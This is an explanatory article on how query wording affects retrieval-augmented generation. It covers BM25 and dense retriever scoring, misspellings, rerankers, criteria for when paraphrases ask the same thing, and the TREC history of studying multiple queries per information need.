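# Paraphrase sensitivity in retrieval and the consistency of AI answers

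## How does wording decide which documents a model sees?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system looks up documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. This lets the model use material that was missing from its training, such as a company's internal files, and lets readers check the answer against its sources. But people who want to know the same thing often word their questions differently, and the search can return different documents depending on the wording.

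The query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" comes from a test collection, a fixed set of documents, information needs and relevance judgments that researchers use to compare search systems. This collection dates from 2022 and holds 138 million short passages. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rewrite the query as different people might phrase it, then ran every version through a range of search systems. The table shows the results for two of these systems, BM25 and ANCE. BM25, the standard lexical retriever, scores documents by the words they share with the query. ANCE is a dense retriever, which turns queries and documents into vectors and compares those. The scores are nDCG@10 values, which range from 0 to 1 and are high when the most useful passages rank at the top of the first ten.

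| Source of the wording | Query | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (the "seed") | What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| A scientist | Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| A child | How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A non-native speaker | What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick | 0.07 | 0.13 |
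| A voice search | Please find solutions for dealing with nausea caused by antibiotic medication | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| A plain paraphrase | What to do when antibiotics make you queasy | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A keyword-style version | Treatment for nausea from antibiotics | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The scientist's version gave the oddest results. With BM25 it retrieved essentially nothing useful in the first ten passages, but with ANCE it did better than the original wording. The child's version did fairly well with BM25 and badly with ANCE. The table covers only seven wordings of one information need, so it is an illustration and can't support averages, but the values within each column vary widely.

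The information need, which is what the person wants to find out or get done, stays the same in every row, while the query, the text that goes into the search system, changes. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, describe a query as a representation, "not necessarily very good or very complete", of a person's information need, and they define relevance as a relation between a document and the need. By that definition, a passage about taking tablets with food is just as relevant to the person who typed "queasy" as to the person who typed "nausea". This distinction mattered when Alaofi and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to grade the retrieved passages. When they showed it the seed query, it gave higher grades to the passages that query had retrieved, so they wrote a short backstory for each need and had the model grade against that instead.

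People choose different words for the same thing more often than most designers expect. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In all five, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that gave access to an object only through its designer's preferred word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. This failure rate does not apply directly to search engines, because a query usually has several words and so more chances to match. But the person searching and the person who wrote the passage also choose their words separately, so their words may still differ, a problem search researchers call vocabulary mismatch.

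### From a question to an evidence set

In the simplest RAG system, the user's question is the query. The retriever scores every document in the collection for that query and selects the k documents with the highest scores, called the evidence set. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question and the evidence set together.

The retriever passes only a tiny part of a collection to the generator. In the question-answering experiments in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) set k to 5 and cut each document to at most 100 words. The generator therefore received at most 500 words per question, from collections of 2.68 million to 14.91 million documents. Anything else in the answer had to come from the model's training, so the answer depends heavily on how the retriever scores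 documents.

### Scoring by shared words

BM25 adds up a contribution from each word, or term, that occurs in both the query and the document. In the form that Robertson and Zaragoza give, the score of document d for query q is

score(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf)

where the sum runs over the shared terms t. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a term is: IDF(t) = log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), with N the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the term. A rare term therefore counts for more than a common one. The second factor depends on tf, the number of times the term occurs in the document. It grows with each repetition but levels off, so the tenth mention adds much less than the second. The ratio dl/avdl compares the document's length with the average, which keeps long documents from winning merely by containing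 more words. The constants k₁ and b are settings. (The k₁ here has nothing to do with the k of the cut-off.) Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances.

A query term that is missing from a document adds nothing to that document's score. This follows from how Robertson and Zaragoza rearrange the underlying probabilities, and it lets a search engine score only documents that contain at least one query word. For each word, the engine keeps a list of the documents that contain it, and it answers a query by merging the lists for the query's words.

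An invented example shows what this does to a reworded question. Suppose a collection has one million passages. The word "antibiotics" occurs in 5,000 of them, "nausea" in 2,000 and "queasy" in 100. With natural logarithms, their IDF values are 5.29, 6.21 and 9.21. A good passage of average length gives advice on this problem. It uses "antibiotics" three times and "nausea" twice, but never "queasy". In this example, k₁ is 1.2 and the score counts only the question's two topic words.

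For the wording with "nausea", the term "antibiotics" contributes 5.29 × 3/4.2, or 3.78, and "nausea" contributes 6.21 × 2/3.2, or 3.88, so the passage scores 7.66. For the wording with "queasy", only "antibiotics" contributes, and the score is 3.78. The passage loses about half its score, although it is just as useful as before. More mentions of "antibiotics" could not make up the difference, because that term can never contribute more than 5.29.

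A second passage, about seasickness on ferries, does the reverse. It contains "queasy" once and neither of the other two words.

| Passage | Query with "nausea" | Query with "queasy" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on antibiotics and nausea | 7.66 | 3.78 |
| Seasickness on ferries | 0 | 4.18 |

If someone searches for why antibiotics make them queasy, a lexical system can rank a page about ferries above one about antibiotics and nausea, because the ferry page contains the rare word "queasy". Most lexical systems trim word endings, so "antibiotic" matches "antibiotics", but trimming doesn't make "queasy" match "nausea".

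This loss affects one document, and the ranking as a whole can still improve. In Alaofi and colleagues' results, the "queasy" wording scored higher than the seed with BM25, 0.35 against 0.23. Other good passages in that collection probably use "queasy" or match the rest of the sentence better, so they moved up as passages like the invented one moved down. The same term weighting may explain the scientist's zero. BM25 also gives weight to "coping" and "strategies", which raises the scores of passages about coping with quite different problems.

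Padding a query with extra words can also change which documents are retrieved. Perçin and colleagues took the query "when does the cannes film festival take place" and had a model add superfluous description, mentioning filmmakers, actors and the picturesque city. A human reader would see the same request, but BM25 has to merge another list of documents for each extra word. In the same tests, such padding hurt BM25 more than it hurt the dense retrievers. On a biomedical collection, it hurt BM25 more than typing errors in a quarter of the words did.

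### Scoring by vectors

A dense retriever compares vectors instead of words. A neural network called the encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with many dimensions. Contriever, a retriever from 2022, uses 768 dimensions, and the 2025 model Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses 4,096. The encoder processes the documents in advance and each query when it arrives. A document's score is usually the cosine similarity of its vector and the query's, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Some systems use the dot product alone.

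The encoder learns from examples. In the standard scheme, described in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022), each example consists of a question, a passage that answers it and several that do not. Training raises the score of the right passage above the others. Because "nausea" and "queasy" appear in similar contexts in many questions and passages about stomach trouble, the two words end up with similar effects on the vector. The advice passage that lost half its BM25 score would keep nearly all of its score under dense retrieval, which is the method's main attraction.

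A dense retriever's training objective pulls questions towards their answers, but it contains no term that makes two wordings of one question land on the same point, so they land a small distance apart. Swapping one word in a query moves its vector, which changes nearly every score in the collection, mostly by very little. In BM25, the same swap changes only the scores of documents that contain the old word or the new one.

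Very little can be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k is 5 and the first three passages are safely ahead. The scores further down look like this:

| Passage | "…if antibiotics cause nausea" | "…when antibiotics make you queasy" |
|---|---|---|
| General page on side effects | 0.809 (4th) | 0.811 (4th) |
| Advice to take the tablets with food | 0.792 (5th) | 0.789 (6th) |
| Symptoms that call for a doctor | 0.788 (6th) | 0.791 (5th) |

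In the first column, the last two passages are 0.004 apart. The new wording lowers one and raises the other by 0.003 each, so they change places. As a result, one user's evidence set includes the advice about food, while the other's includes the warning signs instead.

### What the cut-off does

The scores in that table moved by less than half a percent, but this was enough to replace one of the five passages in the evidence set. Because the cut-off either includes or excludes a document entirely, a small change in score can change which documents the generator receives. If the same shift had only swapped the first and second passages, the generator would still have received both, in a different order.

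If a system passes only the top five passages to the generator, the generator cannot use the sixth unless its designers let it search again. The difference between fifth and sixth place hardly matters to a person looking at a page of search results, since both are in view.

A rewording swaps two documents at the cutoff only if it shifts their scores relative to each other by more than the gap between them. If the fifth passage scores far above the sixth, most paraphrases leave the set unchanged. Gaps are probably narrow for a popular subject in a very large collection, where dozens of passages may make much the same point in similar terms. Swaps there are also the least likely to do harm, because the new passage repeats the one it replaces. A swap does harm when the two passages have nearly equal scores but different contents, as in the table.

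The cut-off can also hide changes. If the generator receives only the top five documents, a paraphrase may reorder everything from sixth place to the thousandth without changing the generator's input. A larger k moves the cut-off down the list, between a different pair of documents.

### Misspelt words

A lexical retriever treats a misspelt word as missing. "Nuasea" matches no passage, except perhaps one with the same misspelling, so the advice passage drops to 3.78 as before. The ferries gain nothing, and "antibiotics" still contributes the same amount. Early dense retrievers handled misspellings worse than lexical ones, even though dense retrievers handle synonyms better, because of a step that comes before the encoder.

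Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own tokens, while unfamiliar strings are broken into fragments. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) examines how this affects retrievers that use BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT's tokenizer keeps "information" as one token but splits the misspelling "infromation" into four: "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". The encoder then uses these fragments, which have little to do with the intended word, to compute the vector for the whole query.

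Zhuang and Zuccon put a single typing error into each of 6,975 real queries, and repeated this ten times with different errors. Every error changed at least one token, and roughly three quarters changed two or three. The queries averaged only seven tokens, so one error typically altered 29 to 43% of the encoder's input. The more tokens an error changed, the worse the ranking became.

Some errors are nearly harmless. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas give the example of "robustnessd", which the tokenizer splits into the two pieces of "robustness" plus a "d", leaving most of the word intact. The effect also depends on which word contains the error. In "Where was president Lincoln born?", misspelling "Lincoln" does more harm than misspelling "was" because "Lincoln" identifies the subject of the question. They found that retrieval suffered most when the errors fell on the distinctive phrases that a question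 shared with its answer passage, usually names, and on words that were rare in the training data.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared older encoders with six retrievers adapted from large language models. The newer retrievers withstood typing errors better, but replacing words with synonyms still lowered the quality of results across model families. Paraphrasing did the most damage when queries were short. So changing "nausea" to "queasy" can still worsen the results of current systems, even though dense retrieval is supposed to handle synonyms well.

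### Mixed designs and second stages

Several designs combine features of the two kinds of retriever. A learned-sparse retriever, of which SPLADE is the best known, still gives each text weights on vocabulary words, but a neural network sets the weights and can put some on related words that the text does not contain. A query with "queasy" may then carry a little weight on "nausea", and the advice passage regains part of the score it lost with BM25. ColBERT, a late-interaction model, keeps a separate vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the scores of those matches.

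Many systems also add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first retriever's top results. It is usually a cross-encoder, which processes the query and one document together. It can judge the fit better than a comparison of two precomputed vectors, but its scores can't be computed in advance, so running it over millions of documents is impractical. Because it sees only the first retriever's shortlist, it can't recover a document left off that list. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also point out that an inferior first ranking harms the second.

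Rerankers are also sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) report that changing "define visceral" to "what is visceral" lowered a BERT reranker's nDCG@10 by 0.26. Changing "right pelvic pain causes" to "causes pelvic pain right" lowered it by 0.18, and misspelling the product name "theraderm" as "thrraderm" lowered it from a perfect 1 to 0. Penha and colleagues chose these cases to show drops, and word order mattered very little on average. Still, the cases show that a particular phrasing can produce a bad result even with a second, more thorough model.

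### Measures of a ranking

Three measures recur in this research. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results. In question answering, researchers often use a looser version that checks whether at least one of the first k passages contains the answer. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, so it is 1 for first place and 0.2 for fifth. Its average over many queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). nDCG@10, used in the opening table, adds up the relevance grades of the first ten documents, giving less weight to documents ranked lower, and divides the total by the score of the best possible order.

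Recall@k suits RAG best because it describes what reaches the generator. Reciprocal rank and nDCG@10 reward rankings that put good documents near the top, which matters most to a person who reads from the top down. All three score one query's ranking at a time against relevance judgments, so they can miss the effects of rewording. If both passages that traded places in the invented example are relevant, Recall@5 is the same for both users, although one never gets the warning signs. In the opening table, the seed and the voice search score 0.23 and 0.26 with BM25, but those scores could be the same whether their top tens shared most of their passages or none.

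### Where wording enters

Wording most visibly affects the ranking of documents, but it can matter before any document has a score. In adaptive retrieval, the model decides whether and when to search, and with what query. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), both the accuracy of the answers and the number of searches changed with the wording, even with a dense retriever. The ranking and its cut-off then determine the evidence set. Finally, wording can affect how the generator reads the evidence, because it works from the user's question as well as the documents. Perçin and colleagues isolated that step by giving generators only correct documents, whatever the question's wording. Typing errors in a tenth of the words then did little harm, but vaguer phrasing, such as asking when the Cannes festival "might" be held, still lowered the share of correct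 answers.

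## When do two wordings ask the same thing?

Different answers to two questions are a fault only when the questions should be treated the same, so anyone who measures inconsistency must first decide which questions those are. Suppose one person asks an assistant for the "best CRM" (customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep track of their customers) and another asks for the "best CRM for a startup". The second request is narrower, so the assistant can reasonably recommend something different, and it would be worse if it ignored "for a startup". But if the second person had typed "bset CRM", a different recommendation would be hard to defend.

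### Four kinds of rewording

A different spelling or word order almost never changes a question's meaning. "Raspeberry pi", for example, can only mean the small computer. But "desert recipes" is a typo for most people and a sensible request for a few, and swapping the cities in "flights from Oslo to Rome" makes it a request for a different trip.

Using synonyms or restructuring a sentence is more likely to change what it asks. "What is doctor zhivago all about" and "dr zhivago synopsis" ask for the same thing, although they share only one word. Penha and colleagues also treat "cures for a bald spot" and "cures for baldness" as paraphrases, which is debatable, because a single bald patch can have a different cause from general hair loss and need a different treatment.

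Adding or dropping a constraint changes the question, even if the user's information need is the same. A founder who types only "best CRM" may have the same need as one who adds "for a startup", but the system can use only the query and whatever it already knows about the user.

Rewordings are hardest to judge when they add a presupposition or reveal who is asking. Someone who changes "Does ibuprofen damage the stomach?" to "Why does ibuprofen damage the stomach?" is assuming that it does and asking for the mechanism. In the earlier table of antibiotic queries, the child's version was "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" This wording suggests a young reader, who needs a simpler answer. It also changes the meaning, because "medicine for sickness" is broader than antibiotics and throwing up is worse than nausea. That change may explain some of the query's low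 score with the dense retriever. Even identical wordings can need different answers, since the right answer to "How much ibuprofen can I take?" is different for an adult and a small child.

Researchers who build sets of paraphrases need a rule for deciding when two wordings ask the same thing. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing", meaning that one could replace the other without changing the answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a more detailed rule. A paraphrase may use similar words and a different sentence structure, but it may not add a condition or change a name, time, place or number. Such rules suit factual questions with one short answer but are harder to apply to requests for advice, where many answers are acceptable and the best one depends on the person.

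### What people change when they write their own queries

Penha and colleagues studied how often real rewordings keep the meaning. They took pairs of queries from UQV100, a collection in which crowd workers read a short backstory describing an information need and typed what they would search for. Three of the researchers sorted 100 pairs by the kind of change, agreed on categories, and labelled another 550 pairs.

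| Kind of change | Example | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | cures for a bald spot / cures for baldness | 215 | 33% |
| Between a natural sentence and keywords | how does zinc relate to wilson's disease / zinc wilson's disease | 118 | 18% |
| Word order | carotid cavernous fistula treatment / treatment carotid cavernous fistula | 37 | 6% |
| More general or more specific | american civil war / number of battles in south carolina during civil war | 172 | 26% |
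| Different aspect | what types of spiders can bite you while gardening / signs of spider bite | 111 | 17% |

By the researchers' definition, the first three rows keep the meaning and make up 57% of the 653 labels, while the last two change it and make up the other 43%. Both writers in every pair had read the same backstory, so people with the same need often ask different questions. One backstory ended with the reader wondering how much a Raspberry Pi costs. Anyone who typed only "raspberry pi" left out the price, and a system that returned a general introduction would have answered that query without telling them the cost.

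The split is approximate. Misspellings, a sixth category in the scheme, are missing from the count because the collection's creators had already corrected the spelling. Including them would raise the share of harmless changes. The three annotators agreed only moderately on the 25 pairs they all labelled, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most about paraphrasing and switching between sentences and keywords. Confusing those two with each other wouldn't affect the split, since both count as keeping the meaning. The scheme has no category for presuppositions or for clues about who is asking.

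### Four standards

Suppose a child asks "can ibuprofen make my tummy hurt" and a hospital specialist asks for "ibuprofen gastrointestinal adverse effects". Even if the two wordings clearly ask the same thing, treating them the same might require a system to retrieve the same documents, retrieve equally good ones, give the same answer in substance, or take the same action.

Requiring both wordings to retrieve the same documents is the strictest standard and the easiest to check, because it takes no judgment about quality. But it gives the wrong result when readers need different sources. A good system might find a patient leaflet for a child and a clinical review for a specialist, and requiring the same documents for both would serve one of them badly. The standard is fairer when the wordings differ only by a typing error, although it still counts a harmless swap between two nearly identical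 passages as a failure.

Requiring only that the documents be equally good would allow the leaflet and the review, provided someone has judged them with the reader in mind. Most relevance judgments record only whether a document fits the need, so the review would probably be rated excellent for the child too. Equal scores can also hide a real difference, as in the earlier example of the food advice and the warning signs.

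Giving the same answer in substance comes closest to what most people would want. The child could get two plain sentences and the specialist a page of figures, as long as both learn that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and the answers don't contradict each other. But it is hard to decide what counts as substance. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to compare pairs of long answers. The model is told to count two answers as consistent if they present the same core information and as inconsistent if they provide different information. The child's and specialist's answers arguably meet both criteria, because they share the core information but differ in detail. The paper also warns that forcing agreement on open-ended questions may remove legitimate variety, and that a consistently wrong system may look more authoritative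 than an erratic one.

When a system can act as well as answer, wordings that ask the same thing should also lead to the same action. If both users asked it to order the drug, it should treat them differently because one is a child. If one adult asked twice in different words, it should place the order both times or neither time. Some actions are internal, such as deciding whether to search. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* counts how often a model changes that decision when a person rewords the question. A changed decision wastes time or money, but the user may never notice if the answer is right either way.

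How consistent the answers should be depends on what the rewording changes. If it changes only spelling or word order, or swaps true synonyms, the answer and any outward action should stay the same. Retrieving different documents is then a problem mainly when it could change the answer or action. If the wording reveals something about the reader, the facts should agree but the presentation may differ. If a constraint changes, the answers may differ too, but they shouldn't contradict each other about the same product.

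### How researchers make paraphrases

To test a system, researchers need many wordings of each question, which they get from people, simple rules or language models. Each source can make the test misleading in a different way.

People who start from a backstory write natural queries but drift in meaning, as the 43% indicates. Those who start from a finished question stay closer to its meaning but may borrow its words. The writers' backgrounds also matter. The human rewordings in *How You Ask Matters!* came from 12 volunteers who frequently used AI tools, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in language technology or a related field. Their habits may differ from those of the general public.

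Rules are easy to apply and repeat. A program can swap two letters, delete small words like "is" and "of", or replace a word with a synonym from a dictionary. Penha and colleagues tried ten automatic methods, some of them using small language models, on 243 queries from two test collections, and checked which of the 2,430 results kept the meaning and made the intended kind of change. Replacing a word with the first synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, worked only 36 to 37% of the time. For example, it turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". The three other paraphrasing methods succeeded in 47 to 63% of cases. A method also failed if it returned the query unaltered, so not all the failures were changes of meaning.

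Some of the rewordings that passed are doubtful too. Penha and colleagues list "what is sustainable medical equipment" as a valid rewording of a query about what "durable medical equipment" consists of. In American health insurance, durable medical equipment is a fixed term for things like wheelchairs and hospital beds, so it would be correct for a search engine to return different pages for "sustainable". They also accepted every change of word order without checking it, including "medical is durable what equipment consist of", which people are unlikely to type.

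Artificial typing errors raise a similar problem. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) points out that robustness tests usually spread errors at a uniform rate, while real people each make certain mistakes often and others hardly at all. A test with a uniform rate may match the average error rate but still fail to represent someone who misspells the same drug name every time.

Language models write more fluent paraphrases than rule-based systems do, with fewer obvious mistakes. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports a manual check of every paraphrase from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in which about 5% had to be corrected because the meaning had shifted. Left uncorrected, such errors could account for up to half of the apparent inconsistency in a system that changes its answer on only 10% of paraphrases.

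Many researchers check paraphrases automatically, often by comparing the vectors of the two wordings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded instructions for a grading task had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. People who rated whether the instructions set the same task gave an average score of 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but people may still doubt that wordings with close vectors mean the same thing. Filtering by vector similarity may also make dense retrievers look less sensitive to paraphrase than they are, because it removes the rewordings that move the vector furthest, and those probably change the retrieved documents most.

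Language models can be too lenient when judging whether two wordings ask the same thing. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests systems that find objects in images from a description, found that language models often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles.

### Queries that already contain the answer

Language models can also spoil a test by writing queries that draw on knowledge the searcher doesn't have yet. A person's first query can use only words they already know, but a language model has probably been trained on thousands of documents about the subject. One UQV100 backstory describes a friend who has health worries after a trip to Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model produced "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which uses terms the searcher would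 more plausibly learn from the results.

Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured how often this happens. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek write queries for the 100 UQV100 backstories, using five prompts, and collected 77,004 queries. They split each query into concepts (words or short phrases) and flagged a concept if it was missing from both the backstory and the human workers' queries for that need (10,835 across all backstories), but prominent in at least two documents already judged relevant. They filtered out very common words.

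The flagged concepts made up 7.40% of all concepts that passed the filter, and they turned up for 97 of the 100 needs. This average includes two prompts that deliberately gave the models material from relevant documents, as a check on the method. Those produced the highest rates, 8.02% and 10.16%. The other three prompts are closer to ordinary practice:

| Source of the query | Flagged share of concepts | Queries with a flagged concept | Top ten documents with a relevance judgment |
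|---|---|---|---|
| Model, backstory only | 6.84% | 33.5% | 59% |
| Model, told to write as an expert | 5.60% | 41.5% | 47% |
| Model, told to avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% | 74% |
| Human workers | 0 by definition | 0 by definition | 91% |

The expert prompt produced the lowest share of flagged concepts but the most queries containing at least one. Its queries were longer, so a single flagged term made up a smaller part of each. Explicitly telling the models to avoid such terms helped, but one query in five still contained one. More capable models did not do better. 71.9% of GPT-4.1's queries were free of flagged concepts, compared with 62.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The subject explained about two thirds of the variation in average rates, far more than the model or the prompt.

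These figures overstate how often models use knowledge that a searcher could not have. Three people examined 220 flagged concepts and judged that 45.5% would require research, below the 50% threshold the researchers had set in advance. Adding concepts that someone might know from personal experience brings the figure to 68.2%. Most of the rest were common knowledge that people hadn't typed, and 9.5% were in the backstory but in a form the program missed. Some flagged terms would probably have appeared in a larger set of human queries. Human workers score zero by definition, so the study can't show that models leak more than people do.

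When Ma and colleagues deleted the flagged terms from 14,755 queries, nDCG@10 fell by 0.066 on average, more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. Scores fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one flagged concept and from 0.208 to 0.116 for those with two or more. The two groups' final scores were about the same, which suggests that the extra flagged terms had given the second group its advantage. But adding a flagged term to queries that had none made scores slightly worse, so adding answer words does not reliably improve results.

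Across all queries, the rate of flagged concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in retrieval scores. Machine-written queries differed from human ones mainly for other reasons, including their general vocabulary. They also retrieved documents that nobody had judged, which nDCG counts as irrelevant. With BM25, human queries scored 0.203 on nDCG, and queries from the plain backstory prompt scored 0.161. The order reversed on bpref, a measure designed for incomplete judgments, where human queries scored 0.169 and the machine-written ones 0.213. Human queries came out ahead again with a reranker. It is therefore risky to conclude from any one of these scores that machine-written queries are easier or harder than human ones.

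Generating extra queries and discarding the suspect ones worked better than any prompt. For 99 of the 100 needs, the researchers could find at least one query without a flagged concept, and five candidates per need were usually enough. Filtering only by flagged concepts lowered nDCG@10 from 0.176 to 0.157, but also requiring vocabulary that human searchers often used raised it to 0.174. However, the filter needs dozens of human queries for every need, and few collections have them. Language models can't easily replace the human check. Of the concepts that people had marked as requiring research, six models classified 16 to 32% as common knowledge. The models seem to overestimate what people know, and they agreed with each other much more than with the human annotators.

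### Do simulated queries behave like real ones?

The problem is older than large language models. *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer, 2022) compared queries generated by simple programs with queries that eight people wrote for 50 topics in a newspaper archive. One kind of program took words from the topic description, and another took them from the relevant documents to simulate a searcher who remembered reading them.

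The eight people's first queries for each topic had average nDCG scores from 0.398 to 0.498, depending on the person. Simulated three-word queries drawn from the topic description scored 0.390, just below the weakest person, while those drawn from the relevant documents scored 0.547, above the best. The researchers came closest to human performance by combining words from the topic description with a few from the relevant documents.

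Average scores were one of their five checks. They also compared how scores varied across topics, whether the queries put competing search systems in the same order, and how many documents a searcher would have to read to reach a given result. The mixed queries did reasonably well on all of these, although the order of the systems matched less well after about the fifth query on a topic. The mixed queries did poorly on the remaining check, word overlap, because they shared few terms with what people had typed. That may not matter much for comparing search engines, but it matters a great deal for testing paraphrase sensitivity, which depends on the words themselves.

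Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, reviewed 24 papers and divided their checks into those that test whether simulated queries look like real ones and those that test whether they perform like them. Across four datasets, standard performance scores such as nDCG and precision correlated strongly with each other (0.77 on average), so reporting several of them adds little. The similarity of two queries correlated only moderately (0.41) with the overlap between their results, so paraphrases that look alike can't be assumed to produce similar evidence. Kruff and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check.

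### Showing the answer to the paraphraser

Some RAG researchers supply the correct answer (the gold answer) when requesting paraphrases, so that the question's meaning doesn't drift. In the consistency-rewards study, the question "What nationality was Person X?" had the answer "American". Without seeing that answer, the paraphrasing model wrote "What was the ethnic background of Person X?", which calls for a different reply. Such cases went away when the prompt included the answer and required every paraphrase to fit it. The researchers used this method for short factual questions but not for long, open-ended ones.

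They tested the effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The system's answers exactly matched the gold answer for 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of paraphrases written with the answer in view, and 27.4% of those written without it. They take the drop to 27.4% as evidence that many of the paraphrases written without the answer had changed the question's meaning. Examples like the nationality question suggest that this probably explains much of the drop. But accuracy alone can't distinguish a paraphrase that changed the meaning from a valid one that the system found harder. If some of the lost accuracy came from valid but harder wordings, then writing paraphrases with the answer in view removed cases that a robustness test is meant to find.

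The bias would make systems look more consistent than they are. A writer who knows the answer can choose the sense of an ambiguous word that fits it, or a more precise term that leads the retriever to the right page. The researchers saw no paraphrase that contained the gold answer, but the mad cow query shows that a writer can use knowledge of the answer without stating it. Keeping the answer from the writer causes the opposite bias, because the paraphrase may change the question, and a system that answers the changed question correctly then looks inconsistent. None of these studies compares the sizes of the two biases.

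*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), which tests models without retrieval, also gives its paraphrasing model both the question and the answer. The human volunteers in *How You Ask Matters!* saw the answers too, and the paper cautions that their paraphrases are not the same as a user's first attempt.

Even then, the meaning can change. One original question in that benchmark asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. A volunteer's version began "Who was born first director of", followed by the two titles, which asks for a person instead of a film. The benchmark marks an answer correct if it contains the gold answer, so a system that correctly answered the volunteer's version with only the director's name would be marked wrong.

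## What did search research find with many queries for one need?

Search researchers compared different wordings of the same information need decades before anyone connected a search engine to a language model. Most standard test collections, though, contain only one query per need. This makes tests cheaper and easier to repeat, but it hides how much the wording matters.

### The Cranfield method

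The usual way to test a search system is named after Cranfield in England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon began building influential test collections in the late 1950s. The procedure has changed little since then, and *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes it. A researcher loads a fixed set of documents into a system and submits the queries one at a time. The system returns a ranked list of documents for each query, and the researcher checks which of them human judges have marked as relevant. A measure such as nDCG@10 scores each list, and the system's result is the average score over all the needs. Competing systems get the same documents, queries and judgments, so their averages can be compared.

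Cleverdon's second collection held short records of 1,400 research papers. His students checked every record against all 221 questions, or about 309,000 pairs. Nobody could check every one of the 138 million passages behind the antibiotics example this way, so large collections rely on pooling. Several systems search for the same need, the organisers merge the top results from each into a pool, and judges read only the pool. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, builds its main collections this way.

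Judging is expensive, and every extra query brings up more documents to judge. Using one query per need also removes differences between users, so researchers can compare systems with fewer tests. Alaofi and colleagues call this the "single query assumption" and credit it with helping to make evaluation consistent and reusable. Retrieval also improved under this approach. According to *TREC* (2007), the effectiveness of the best systems had doubled since the conference began.

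The founders of retrieval testing had wanted more variety in test questions. In the 1950s Cleverdon's collaborator Thorne suggested logging the questions that library users asked and preparing 100 test questions typical of the log. Alaofi and colleagues recount that Cleverdon stressed the need for "representative" questions. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed an "ideal" test collection, with requests that varied in content, type, source and origin.

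Spärck Jones and Bates gave another reason for extra queries in 1977. Different requests retrieve different relevant documents, so they recommended additional queries "specifically designed to exhaust the relevant document set". These queries were meant to find everything worth judging, whether or not real users would type them. TREC adopted much of the 1975 plan, but Alaofi and colleagues say that its organisers gave far more attention to pooling and consistent judgments than to varied queries.

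### The 1999 Query Track

TREC returned to the idea in the late 1990s. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 1998 Query Track, researchers didn't have enough queries of different types and had no way to get enough relevance judgments for new ones. Writing new queries for old needs avoided the problem, because judges had already assessed documents for those needs. Under the plan in NIST's *Query Track*, each group would write its own variants, then run all the groups' variants on its own system. The 1999 track had 23 sets of queries for 50 needs.

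Buckley and Walz (1999), in *The TREC-8 Query Track*, point out that a system's average score can hide how much its rank varies between needs. In a typical TREC task, the best system overall came first on perhaps 5 to 10% of the needs, and systems well below average often came first on just as many. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015), in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, quote the track's main conclusion that queries on the same topic were "extremely variable" while systems were "only somewhat variable". Buckley and Walz did not present this as a formal finding. Some of the queries were "blundered", and several entries were versions of the same basic system, which would make systems look more alike than they are.

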